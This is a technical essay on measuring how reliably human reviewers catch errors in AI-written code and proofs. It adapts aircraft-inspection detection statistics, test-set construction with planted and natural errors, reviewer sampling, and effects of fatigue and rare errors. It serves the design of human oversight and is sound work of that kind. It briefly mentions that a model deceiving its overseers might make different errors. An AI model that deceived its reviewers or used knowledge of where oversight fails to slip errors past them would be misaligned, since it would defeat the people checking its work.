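P(catch) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

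An overseer whose ability equals the error's difficulty, b, catches the error half the time. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of catching it rises with ability. If b is 1 and a is 1.5, an overseer with ability 0 catches the error 18% of the time, one with ability 1 catches it 50% of the time, and one with ability 2 catches it 82% of the time.

Some overseers will reject a faulty output by luck, without having seen what is wrong with it. A longer version of the model allows for this with a floor, c:

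P(reject) = c + (1 − c) × P(catch)

With a floor of 10%, the overseer with ability 0 would reject the faulty output 26% of the time. Both versions assume that, for an overseer of known ability, the results on different errors are independent. Two errors in the same function would probably break this assumption, so an analyst should treat them as one item.

The model needs a lot of data, and the 12 attempts at the hardest task in the silent-defect experiment would leave b almost unknown. The order of difficulty can also differ between groups. A memory fault may be easy for systems programmers and hard for data scientists who are just as good overall. Exam designers look for questions whose difficulty differs this way by comparing how people from different groups with the same total score do on each question.

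Estimating b for a new error requires people to try to catch it, unless the error's features can predict its difficulty. Peh and colleagues cite work from 1998 in which the design features of test questions predicted their difficulty. The silent defects provide faint evidence of the same pattern. Two tasks had nearly the same fault, in which the code kept the first entry it found instead of comparing timestamps, and programmers repaired it 33% of the time in one task and 45% in the other. With only 11 or 12 attempts at each, the similar repair rates could be due to chance.

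The ability gap between the AI model and the overseer cannot separate a strong model's glaring errors from its subtle ones, because the gap is the same for all of them. It may help predict how the whole curve moves when a company adopts a stronger model. The choice of test for the overseer's ability still matters, because research reviewed by Peh and colleagues found that people's ability to work with AI is distinct from their ability to work alone.

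### A scale for code review

Take, as a running example, a company whose reviewers check code written by an AI agent. It plants errors in the code and defines the difficulty of each one as

x = log2(minutes an expert needs to confirm the error)

The difficulty x is the base-2 logarithm of the number of minutes it takes to confirm an error, so each step up the scale doubles the time. An error that takes one minute has x = 0, one that takes two has x = 1, one that takes eight has x = 3 and one that takes 64 has x = 6. The logarithm is useful because five extra minutes matter a lot for an error that takes two minutes but hardly at all for one that takes an hour.

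To measure x, the company gives each faulty piece of code to five experienced programmers who are not among its reviewers. They know that the code contains one fault and have two hours to demonstrate it, for instance with an input that produces a wrong result. The company records how long each programmer takes. If there are 40 errors and the average attempt takes 20 minutes, this requires about 67 hours of programmers' time.

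Some experts will run out of time, and the company shouldn't discard their attempts. Suppose three experts confirm an error in 30, 50 and 90 minutes and two fail. The median of all five is 90 minutes, which gives x = 6.5. Averaging the logarithms of the three successful times gives 51 minutes, or x = 5.7, which makes the error look much easier than it was. Kwa and colleagues based task lengths on successful attempts only, and 286 of 558 attempts on their longer tasks succeeded, so they may have underestimated the difficulty of some hard tasks.

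Using several experts also protects the shape of the curve. The Department of Defense warns that errors in measuring size make the fitted slope too shallow. In a straight-line fit, the slope shrinks by this factor:

variance of true sizes ÷ (variance of true sizes + variance of measurement error)

Suppose the true difficulties are spread evenly from x = 1 to x = 6 (a variance of about 2.1) and one expert's time is typically off by a factor of two (an error variance of 1). With one expert per error, the estimated slope is about two-thirds of its true value. With five, it is about nine-tenths. The effect on a curve fitted to hits and misses is similar. If the curve is too shallow, the estimate of h90 is too low and the estimated share of the hardest errors that reviewers catch is too high.

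The company would do better to measure how long errors take to confirm than to ask experts to guess. The Department of Defense gives similar advice for crack inspection. Crack depth may matter more than length for how long a part will last, but if inspectors can measure only the length, the analyst should fit the curve to length and convert the result to depth afterwards. Similarly, a company that mainly cares about how long its tasks take to do can fit the curve to measured confirmation times and record task times separately.

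### Avoiding a circular scale

Ranking the errors by how many reviewers missed them would take less work, but this ranking is circular, as it was for the six coding tasks. It can even produce a falling detection curve from errors that are all equally hard to catch.

Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each of six errors. If 12 reviewers try each error, the observed catch rates will typically range from about 20% to about 60% by chance alone. Someone who ranks the errors by those rates and then plots the rates against the ranking will get a falling curve, even though all six errors are equally hard to catch.

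The remedy is to calibrate the scale on one group of people and test a different group. If a second group of 12 reviewers tried the same six errors, their catch rates would scatter around 40% in no particular order, and the false curve would disappear. In the running example, the five outside experts calibrate the scale and the company's reviewers take the test. The company should fix every value of x before the reviewers start. Kwa and colleagues took a similar approach, basing difficulty on how long tasks took humans and measuring success rates on AI agents. They contrast this with item response theory, which estimates difficulty from the results under study.

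The two groups must be different people, and the company must describe the calibrating group precisely. A factor of 5 to 18, like the one between METR's contractors and maintainers, would move an error by 2.3 to 4.2 steps on the code-review scale, so a two-minute error would become a 10- to 36-minute error. A result such as "h90 is eight minutes" therefore means little unless the company says which group's times it used.

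### Testing whether the scale works

Even a carefully measured scale may fail to predict which errors people catch. To check, the company fits the curve and then compares detection rates among errors of equal difficulty. Suppose 20 reviewers try every error, and the curve predicts a 70% detection rate at x = 3. On average, 14 reviewers should catch an error of that difficulty, and the number would usually fall between 10 and 18 by chance. If three errors at x = 3 are caught by 6, 13 and 19 reviewers, something other than x is affecting detection.

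Some leftover variation is normal, and the weld inspection trial found it even with crack depth, a physical measurement. The size of the variation matters because it lowers the average detection rate on errors that seem easy.

Suppose reviewers catch a typical error of x = 3 (eight minutes) 90% of the time, and each extra step of difficulty lowers the log-odds of catching it by 1. Suppose also that half of the errors measured at x = 3 behave as if they were two steps easier, and the other half as if they were two steps harder. Reviewers catch about 98% of the easier half and 55% of the harder half, for an average of 77%. The average is below 90% because the catch rate rises by only 8 percentage points for the easier errors but falls by 35 for the harder ones. To reach an average of 90%, the company would have to restrict the reviewers to errors of about three and a half minutes.

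Measurements of AI agents show the same effect. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that ignoring differences between tasks of equal length makes the task length that agents complete 80% of the time seem roughly ten times too long. The slope of the curve is also easy to misread. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from many different tasks cannot separate how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task from how the tasks differ. For overseers, a shallow curve could mean that detection fades gradually as errors get harder, or that it drops sharply at a different point for each error.

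Leftover differences also widen the margin of uncertainty that an analysis should report. In a Department of Defense example based on real inspections of four disks, the best estimate of a90 was 60 mils (thousandths of an inch) whether or not the analysis allowed for differences between the disks. But a90/95 was 132 mils when the analysis treated the disks as alike and 788 mils when it allowed for their differences. The smaller figure reflects uncertainty about the average of those four disks, while the larger one also accounts for how much the next disk might differ from them.

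### When one number is not enough

If reviewers still catch some errors much more often than others of equal difficulty, the company should look for a second variable that explains why. A likely one is whether the error is visible on the screen or can be found only by comparing two things.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals to review an analysis plan and a finished data notebook containing planted defects. Five defects were stated openly in the text, such as a decision to drop everyone who had not used the product from a study of who uses it. Between 5 and 14 people caught each of these. Reviewers could find another three only by checking a claim against its evidence, and 3, 0 and 0 people caught them. One of the two that everyone missed was a description of a data-cleaning step that the code never performed.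 An expert who knew that the notebook contained an error might well have found it in a few minutes, so a low x would not have reliably predicted that reviewers would catch it.

Part of the gap comes from the design, which gave people two chances to catch each of the five open defects, once in the plan and once in the notebook. In the notebook alone, people made 28 of 100 possible catches of open defects (28%) and 3 of 60 possible catches of the others (5%). The difference is still large, but it rests on only eight defects, which may differ in other ways too.

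The company can add visibility to its model as a variable v, which is 1 if the fault shows on the screen and 0 if it does not:

log-odds of a catch = β0 − β1x + β2v

If β1 is 1 and β2 is 2, a visible fault is as easy to catch as a hidden one that an expert can confirm in a quarter of the time. This version assumes that visibility shifts the curve without changing its slope. If detection also falls at a different rate for hidden faults, they need a separate curve.

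The model must include a second variable if that variable changes the detection rate at a given x and may be distributed differently in real work than in the trial. If half of the planted faults are visible but only a tenth of the real ones are, a single curve will overstate how many real faults reviewers catch. Even if the proportions match, a single curve gives only an average detection rate, which is not enough if the company needs reviewers to catch hidden faults in particular. The company should choose the second variable before the trial, because with only 40 errors, some irrelevant feature will probably separate the caught errors from the missed ones by chance.

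## Building a test set of AI outputs with known errors

The code-review company now needs faulty code at many points along its difficulty scale. It collects outputs from its AI agent, determines which ones contain an error and where, and measures how long experts take to confirm each error. It then mixes in outputs without errors and hides the set from its reviewers until the trial.

The outputs should come from the same agent and the same kinds of task that reviewers see at work. The Department of Defense wants test specimens to match real parts even in surface finish, because surface texture can change the number of false alarms. For example, a specimen that represents a lathe-turned part should also be made on a lathe. For code, the equivalent features are length, naming and comments.

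### Planted errors and the agent's own errors

The easiest way to make a flaw of known size in metal is to cut one. A machinist can use electric sparks to erode a narrow notch of closely controlled length. According to the Department of Defense, inspectors can use such notches to check whether a probe covers the whole part, but not to determine how an inspection responds to real fatigue cracks. A notch is an open slot, whereas the faces of a fatigue crack press together. A trial with unrepresentative flaws may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy".

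The handbook's procedure therefore uses the notch only to start a crack. The laboratory loads the specimen between 10,000 and 50,000 times, until a real crack grows from the notch. It then machines the notch away and checks under magnification that no trace of it remains. It also breaks some specimens open to see the true shape of the cracks.

An error inserted into finished code may leave traces, such as a comment that still describes the correct version, and a reviewer can spot the mismatch without understanding the error. When an agent misreads a requirement, its comments will often repeat the misreading, so the reviewer has no mismatch to spot.

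The company could instead have the agent make the errors itself. It might give the agent a brief with one requirement missing, keep the outputs that break that requirement, and show them to reviewers with the full brief. The errors would then be in the agent's own style, and the company would still know where they were. However, this method would produce only errors caused by a missing requirement, so the company would need other methods as well. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, like those that every AI critic missed in Litvak's test.

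Errors the agent made without prompting are the most realistic, but the company knows only about the ones somebody found. If the agent makes equal numbers of easy and hard errors, and people eventually find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, four-fifths of the known errors will be easy. Natural flaws can also be scarce. Annis and Gandossi (2012), in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, write that cracks representative of those in nuclear plants can be very expensive or impossible to obtain, which tempts experimenters to use too few.

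A sensible compromise is to plant most of the errors and use natural ones as a check. With 30 planted and 10 natural errors, the company can fit the curve to the planted ones and see whether reviewers catch the natural ones about as often as the curve predicts. Ten errors would reveal only a large discrepancy, which is the kind that matters most. The Department of Defense suggests a similar comparison between the signals from specimen flaws and those from rejected parts.

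### How researchers built FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of flawed AI reasoning. Its five datasets contain both planted and natural errors. The group that built the collection also tested whether people could check GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the errors | How the researchers established the truth |
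|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted them into correct solutions | Researchers checked and revised each one |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science problems | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and experts revised them | Experts, most with PhDs, checked the correct and flawed solutions |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into half of the programs | Test cases, then two programmers |
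| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | An answer key and two clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made them while arguing for assigned answers | Two or three experts judged every sentence |

For the science problems, Recchia and colleagues asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and wanted each solution to have one unambiguous first mistake. The experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts, so a company that uses an AI model to plant errors should plan for people to rework them.

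The flawed programs in Python650 all contain bugs that GPT-4 missed when prompted to find them. Selecting bugs this way removes obvious errors with little effort, but programmers may easily spot bugs that an AI model misses, so the company would still have to measure how hard the bugs are for people to find.

In four of the mathematics and science problems, the corrupted solution still reached the right final answer. An overseer who checked only the answer would accept it, and whether that counts as a miss depends on what the company wants from its overseers. Each label should therefore specify whether the working, the result or both are wrong.

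Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws are always somewhat artificial. A model trying to deceive its overseers might make different kinds of errors.

### Establishing the truth about hard outputs

The trial needs some errors that most reviewers will miss, so the company needs a way to identify errors that doesn't depend on people like its reviewers. If the company plants an error in an output, it knows about that error however hard it is to find, but it still has to show that the rest of the output is correct.

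For code, the company can write tests that neither the agent nor the reviewers see. A failed test proves that the code has a fault, but a passed one shows only that the code works for that input. For Python650, the researchers kept a planted bug only if the program failed the benchmark's test cases. Two programmers then judged each program independently. A university lecturer in computer science decided the 32 cases where they disagreed with each other or with the original label. The researchers dropped two problems because the programs' output depended on the version of Python.

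Where no test exists, the company can ask a panel of experts to label the outputs and give them as much time as they want, but the labels may still be unreliable. The clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's medical answers could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. In 97 of the 319 cases (30%), neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed, so they marked those cases as unreliable.

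Experts' judgements can also depend on what they expect. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time before that and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians, who shared the questions between them, showed no change in how often they agreed. To be safe, the company shouldn't tell a labelling panel how many errors to expect.

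Panels that vote on errors tend to discard or miss the hardest ones. CELS labelled a sentence ambiguous if only one expert objected to it, and left it out of its tests. This removed 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%). Suppose each of two experts independently has a 90% chance of noticing an easy error and a 50% chance of noticing a hard one. Both notice the easy error 81% of the time, but the hard one only 25% of the time. Half the time, only one expert notices the hard error, so it is excluded as ambiguous. The remaining 25% of the time, neither does, so it is recorded as correct.

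Experts should decide labels by demonstration rather than by vote when they can. If one programmer finds an input that breaks the code, the code should be labeled incorrect even if four others saw nothing wrong with it.

The company can also store the agent's old code and wait for faults to appear in use. This will identify some of the code as faulty, and each repair will show where the fault was. The method is slow and favours errors that are easy to notice in use, but it sometimes corrects experts' judgments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an AI model's attempts at ten research problems in mathematics. The correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recounts that OpenAI at first thought one attempt was likely to be correct but reassessed it after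 criticism from specialists and others.

Once the company knows where each error is, the outside programmers can measure its difficulty, which may differ from what the company intended. The Department of Defense warns that small cracks made for inspection trials often come out much larger than planned, and that trials tend to contain too many large ones. The company could plant 60 errors, have five programmers time each one (about 100 hours in total at 20 minutes an attempt), and keep the 40 that best cover the range of difficulty where it expects detection to fall. It must choose the 40 before any reviewer sees them.

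### Proofs that a computer has checked

Some AI outputs in mathematics have conclusions that are certain, even though almost no overseer could check them unaided. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code.

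If a test set uses the Lean-checked manuscripts as error-free items and the withdrawn ones as faulty items, the three withdrawals supply only one error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the construction that argument was meant to support. Counting them as three independent errors would overstate how much the trial had measured.

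The error-free items need careful checking even when they come with Lean code, because Lean verifies only the statement that someone typed in, which may differ from the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and the statement doesn't exclude it. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

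A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the written one. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that the team and one of the original proof's authors read the formal version of the theorem, which is from quantum computing, and every definition it relied on. Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and the Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile them and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

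Even if the formal and written statements of a theorem match exactly, the Lean proof may not follow the written proof that human overseers read in a trial. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written argument published with it. The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument is sound. If a mathematician rejected such an argument because of a real gap, a trial that relied on the Lean check would wrongly record a false alarm. To avoid this, the company running the trial would need to have experts check the written proof step by step, or ask overseers only whether the theorem is true.

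Drafts written before formalization exposed a mistake are a more promising source. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes an AI-assisted paper that had passed several AI reviews. When the author asked an AI model to translate it into Lean, the process exposed gaps in two of the arguments within about a day, and the model repaired them. The draft with the gaps would be a test item with natural errors in known places, and the repaired version would be its sound counterpart.

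*PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports something similar for a paper about neural causal models, which its own authors ran through an AI system. The system proved 20 of the 29 results in Lean and refuted two that could not be repaired. People made these errors, so they may differ from an AI model's. But a refutation is much stronger evidence of an error than a failed formalization, which may only mean that the translator got stuck.

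Sienicki and Sienicki suggest distinguishing among confirmed errors, unresolved gaps in a proof, missing explanations that a reader could supply, and checks too shallow to support a verdict. Only confirmed errors clearly belong among the faulty items. An experimenter who wants to include gaps should decide beforehand whether reviewers are supposed to report them.

### Adding error-free outputs

The Department of Defense recommends at least three unflawed inspection sites for each flawed one, and accepts no fewer than one. Error-free items discourage reviewers from rejecting everything and let researchers estimate the false-alarm rate. Inspectors must not know whether there are any flaws, or how many. A reviewer who knew that 40 items were faulty and had found 38 would search the rest differently.

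Including three sound items for every faulty one takes a lot of time when items are slow to review. With 40 faulty items and 120 sound ones, at an hour each, every reviewer needs 160 hours, or four working weeks, and twenty reviewers need 3,200 hours. Using only 40 sound items would halve the time but make the estimate of each reviewer's false-alarm rate less precise. For a reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of sound code, an estimate from 40 sound items is typically off by about five percentage points, compared with about three for 120 items. A company that needs only the team's average may accept less precise individual estimates. However, half the code its reviewers saw would be faulty, which is even further from ordinary work, where errors are rarer and attention may slip.

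The company could reach the three-to-one ratio with fewer reviewer hours, because the Department of Defense counts sites, not specimens. If a bolt hole has a crack on one side, the other side can serve as an unflawed site. Similarly, if a reviewer gives a separate verdict on each of four functions in a piece of code, one hour of work covers four sites. The company could then spread 40 faults over 160 functions in 40 pieces of code, and each reviewer would need only 40 hours.

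Counting each function separately works only if a verdict on one gives no clue about the others. If each piece of code contained exactly one fault, a reviewer could stop after finding it. The company should place the faults at random, which would leave about 12 of the 40 pieces with no fault and give some of them two or more. Even then, functions that call one another may be too closely connected to count separately.

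The correct version of each output with a planted error makes a good error-free item, provided that no reviewer sees both versions. The two match in topic, length and style, so reviewers can't use those features to tell which one contains the error. The correct version can also be assigned the same difficulty as the flawed one, although it has no error to confirm. The company can then check whether false alarms become more common in code where errors are harder to find.

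Showing that an output has no errors is harder than showing that it has one. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues asked programmers for one failing test if they thought a program was wrong and four passing tests if they thought it was right, but four passing tests are weak evidence that a program is correct. An output can also reach the correct conclusion and still contain errors. The programmers read 648 explanations in which an AI had correctly judged whether a program worked, and they found problems in 323 of them.

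### How a test set goes bad

Test items are expensive, so the code-review company will want to reuse them. The Department of Defense warns that a demonstration is "tainted" if the inspectors have become familiar with its specimens. It allows a small separate set for practice and recommends keeping one master set to compare any duplicates against. The company could do the same, and withhold results from reviewers until everyone has finished.

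Familiarity with test items improves reviewers' results only on those items. Suppose reviewers caught 60% of errors at x = 4 in the first trial. If they now catch 85% of the same errors but still 60% of new errors at x = 4, they are remembering the items. They will probably also review the old items faster. If they improve on both old and new items, they may have become better reviewers. The company therefore needs some new items in every trial.

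A leak can look much the same, but it may start suddenly or affect only one team. Version control is a risk because reviewers who can see the code's history can see where someone changed it. Reviewers might also paste items into an outside AI tool, and later versions of that tool could be trained on them. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and the withdrawals are public, so overseers may already know which ones failed.

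Including correct versions of the faulty items helps show whether the answers have leaked to reviewers. A reviewer who has heard that a refund function is wrong, for example, may reject the correct version too. If reviewers start wrongly rejecting the correct versions of old faulty items more often, but not other correct code, someone has probably shared the answers.

Errors that the company doesn't know about distort both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. If a supposedly sound item contains one, reviewers who correctly reject the item are counted as raising false alarms. Agreement among reviewers can reveal such an error. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, about two of 20 reviewers should reject a sound item, and they should give different reasons. If nine reject it and point to the same line, that line is probably wrong. In an item with a planted error, an extra error can inflate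 the detection rate, because a reviewer may reject the code for the extra error without seeing the planted one.

To tell these cases apart, the company should ask reviewers to locate the fault and, preferably, give an input that triggers it. Written explanations are harder to score. In the medical part of FindTheFlaws, one clinician's descriptions of GPT-4's errors matched the reference descriptions in only 34% of 125 flawed answers, as judged by an AI model.

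A label can also mark an error that isn't in the model's output. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an early audit of one of OpenAI's proofs that appeared to find a condition stated backwards. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol marked the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol now meant the probability of success. The auditors later withdrew the objection. If the altered text had gone into a test set, the set would have contained an error that the model never made.

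The best reviewers may appear to do worst on an item with this kind of false label, because they correctly see nothing wrong. The experts should recheck any item that strong reviewers miss more often than weak ones, without knowing how a correction would affect the results. They should check items whose scores seem normal just as carefully. If the company rechecked only its reviewers' misses, it would remove bad labels that lowered the detection rate and keep those that raised it.

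## Choosing the overseers and the working conditions

If the code-review company tested its five best programmers in a quiet room with no time limit, the resulting curve would not predict what a tired reviewer catches late on a Friday with 30 changes still in the queue.

A detection curve holds only for the process that produced it. That process includes the inspector and the instrument, but also the procedures, the management and the physical surroundings, according to *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* (Spencer, Borgonovi and colleagues, 1993), a protocol for trials in working hangars. In code review, the equivalents of the last three are the queue, the deadline, the AI assistant and the steps a reviewer must take to send a change back.

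A low detection rate can therefore have causes other than the reviewers. Rummel and Rathke think that engineering and management cause more unreliable inspection than human factors do, for example by choosing the wrong tool for the job, although engineers most often blame human factors.

If company policy requires two approvals, the company should test pairs of reviewers. Two people who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but the second reviewer will often miss the same errors as the first. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes an experiment from the 1960s in which ten experienced inspectors did the same task independently. Accuracy on critical defects improved as results from the first six inspectors were combined, but adding the other four helped little.

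Bertović also tested whether people make less effort when they share a job. Participants who expected somebody to repeat their work tried as hard as those who worked alone. Those who checked the work of a supposedly more experienced colleague did better, although she had expected them to do worse. She thinks the experiments' design may partly explain these results, so the company shouldn't assume its own pairs would behave the same way.

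### Who should take the test

The Department of Defense considers it unacceptable to test only the inspector known to perform best. It wants several inspectors drawn at random from everyone eligible to do the work by certification, training or physical ability. A US Air Force bulletin on inspection procedures likewise refers to what "typical field or depot level inspectors" can detect.

A random draw from the staff list can still mislead if some people do much more of the work than others. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, part of an online handbook on damage tolerance, recommends drawing inspectors in proportion to how many inspections each performs. Another option is to test a random sample at each certification level and weight each level's results by its share of the work.

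Suppose half of the company's reviewers are senior, but they do only 20% of the reviews. At x = 4, senior reviewers catch 80% of errors and junior reviewers catch 50%. A trial of senior reviewers alone would measure a detection rate of 80%, and a trial of reviewers drawn at random from the staff list would measure about 65%. But the rate for the code the company ships is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%.

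Asking for volunteers would bias the sample, because the busiest reviewers are the least likely to come forward and may miss the most errors. The company should hold the trial during working hours and record who declined. It should also select reviewers from several teams, since reviewers on the same team share a manager, a checklist and habits. When Spencer and colleagues estimate differences between facilities, they treat each facility as one data point, however many inspectors it supplies.

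Drawing overseers at random is better than choosing people of average experience. The studies that Bertović reviews disagree about whether experienced inspectors perform better, and even inspectors with equal experience got different results.

### What field trials found

The best-known field trials, nicknamed "Have Cracks – Will Travel", took place at US Air Force bases. *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift* (2014) dates them to 1974–1978. The Lockheed-Georgia Company took cracked aircraft parts from base to base for the technicians there to inspect. The technicians missed many cracks that designers had assumed they would find.

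Engineers still dispute how well laboratory results carry over to the hangar, where parts may be dirty or hard to reach and nobody has prepared the inspector for a test. In 2005, a NATO research group published a report on using records from aircraft in service instead. When an inspector finds a crack, an engineer can estimate how large it was at earlier inspections and count those inspections as misses. A software company can do something similar by using its version history to trace a fault to the change that introduced it and the reviewer who approved it. These records still leave out faults that are never discovered.

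The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) measures how much inspectors differ. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on the same ten tasks, many of them on a Boeing 737 kept for research. In one task, they looked for cracks growing from beneath rivet heads. The length at which an inspector found 90% of cracks was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches for 11 of them, and 0.91 inches for the twelfth.

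If the experimenters had tested only three of the 12 inspectors, chosen at random, they would have had a 75% chance of leaving out the weakest. Testing all 12 on a different task might not have revealed the problem either, because inspectors who did well on one task did not necessarily do well on others. A company therefore can't test its reviewers on billing code and assume the best will also be the best at finding security faults.

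For most of the inspectors, searching for cracks affected performance more than deciding whether something was a crack. Some read their job cards, the written instructions for each task, only to learn which area to inspect, while others used them to work out where flaws were likely. The FAA associates performance with the use of the cards, the time taken, peripheral vision and aviation experience, though 12 people are too few to separate these influences.

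Inspectors do not always differ this much. In the weld inspection trial described earlier, how visible a crack was depended far more on the crack than on the inspector. Those inspectors looked at prepared images, whereas the airline inspectors had to search an aircraft. Overseeing an AI agent by reading a long log is probably more like searching an aircraft. Most researchers in Bertović's review assume that inspectors differ even more in the field than in experiments.

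### When errors are rare

If a quarter of the items in a test set are faulty, reviewers have far more errors to find than in a normal week. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found the same pattern in newly trained airport screeners. They traced much of the effect to people wanting more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, which also leads them to raise fewer false alarms.

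The best evidence from ordinary work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a special session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in the normal workload may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists in the special session also knew they were in a study.

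In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on how well radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones. But their measure of accuracy doesn't register changes in how cautious radiologists are, so radiologists could still have missed a larger share of abnormalities when these were rare.

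An effect as large as the one in breast screening would greatly reduce the code-review company's h90. A fall in detection from 88% to 70% lowers the log-odds of a catch by about 1.1. If each step up the difficulty scale lowers the log-odds by 1, as in the earlier example, and the trial puts h90 at eight minutes, then h90 in ordinary work would be about 3.6 minutes. There appears to be no published measurement of this effect in people reviewing AI-written code, so the company can't simply apply this correction, but it shouldn't assume that the effect is zero.

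The trial can't easily include faults at a realistic rate. If one change in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer would have to read 4,000 changes to meet 40 faults, which would take about two working years at an hour each. Spencer and colleagues faced the same problem with aircraft, where inspectors see very few flaws. They recommend matching the real proportion if possible and otherwise using the Department of Defense's ratio of three sound sites to each flawed one. The published results should then give the share of flawed sites in the trial and compare it with the share in real inspections.

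### Long shifts, deadlines and runs of good work

The classic experiment on long periods of monitoring, reported by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948, grew out of wartime concern about radar operators. People watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and had to notice its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that.

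Results from inspection are less clear. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes two studies in which people checked rivets for flaws in sessions arranged like a day shift. Misses and false alarms increased both within sessions and from the first session to the second, but in one of the studies the researchers called the differences "relatively small". Bertović reviews another experiment, in which heat, noise and long shifts made no significant difference to ultrasonic inspection. Critics said the simulated conditions were milder than those in real nuclear plants.

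Deadlines can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The FAA cites research on factory inspection in which people with limited time rejected more bad items, but also more good ones. A hurried code reviewer might instead approve more of both, because approving a change takes one click and rejecting it means writing an explanation. Bertović and colleagues found that time pressure made ultrasonic inspectors less precise and their results more variable, while other researchers found that moderate stress could improve performance on a familiar task. The company therefore needs to measure the effect of its own deadlines.

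A long run of correct outputs can also make people miss more errors. In a 1993 experiment on complacency by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who review an AI agent that is right week after week are working under constant reliability. If the second or third item in a trial is obviously faulty, reviewers will be on guard before the company has measured anything.

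Feedback probably helps people catch more errors, as it seems to have done for the programmers who improved after they saw their first results. Code reviewers seldom learn what they missed, or learn it months later, so a trial that gives them feedback after each item tests them under conditions they don't have at work.

### Running the trial

Spencer and colleagues recommend a full dress rehearsal with the people who will run the real trial, followed by a discussion of what went wrong. The code-review company could rehearse with two or three reviewers who won't be in the trial, to check that the instructions are clear and the items open properly. The trial's reviewers should then practise on separate items until they are used to the format, so that their first scores don't reflect how quickly they learn the software.

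Each reviewer should get the items in a different random order. Otherwise, everyone would reach the same faults when tired, and those faults would look harder to catch than they are. But a fully random order would break up the long run of correct work that the study needs to recreate, so the company can start each reviewer with a day or two of correct changes and randomize the rest.

Reviewers should work at their normal pace in the trial. If they usually handle eight changes a day between meetings, they should do the same here, meetings included. In its handbook, the Department of Defense suggests testing a process at both ends of its permitted range, so if reviewers spend 20 minutes to an hour on a change, the company could set some sessions at each limit. The department also warns against tuning the procedure to get a high score. A company that introduces a new checklist for the trial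 has to keep using it afterwards.

Neither the reviewers nor the person who briefs them and answers their questions should know how many items are faulty. Spencer and colleagues call this person the monitor and want written rules for the role, because telling one inspector more than another can change the results. They also suggest disguising specimens so that an inspector can examine the same one twice without realizing it. The company could rename the variables in a few functions and show those functions to the same reviewers again some weeks later. According to AFGROW, repeated inspections of one crack give no information about how cracks differ, so the company should use the repeats to measure each reviewer's consistency and not count them as extra errors.

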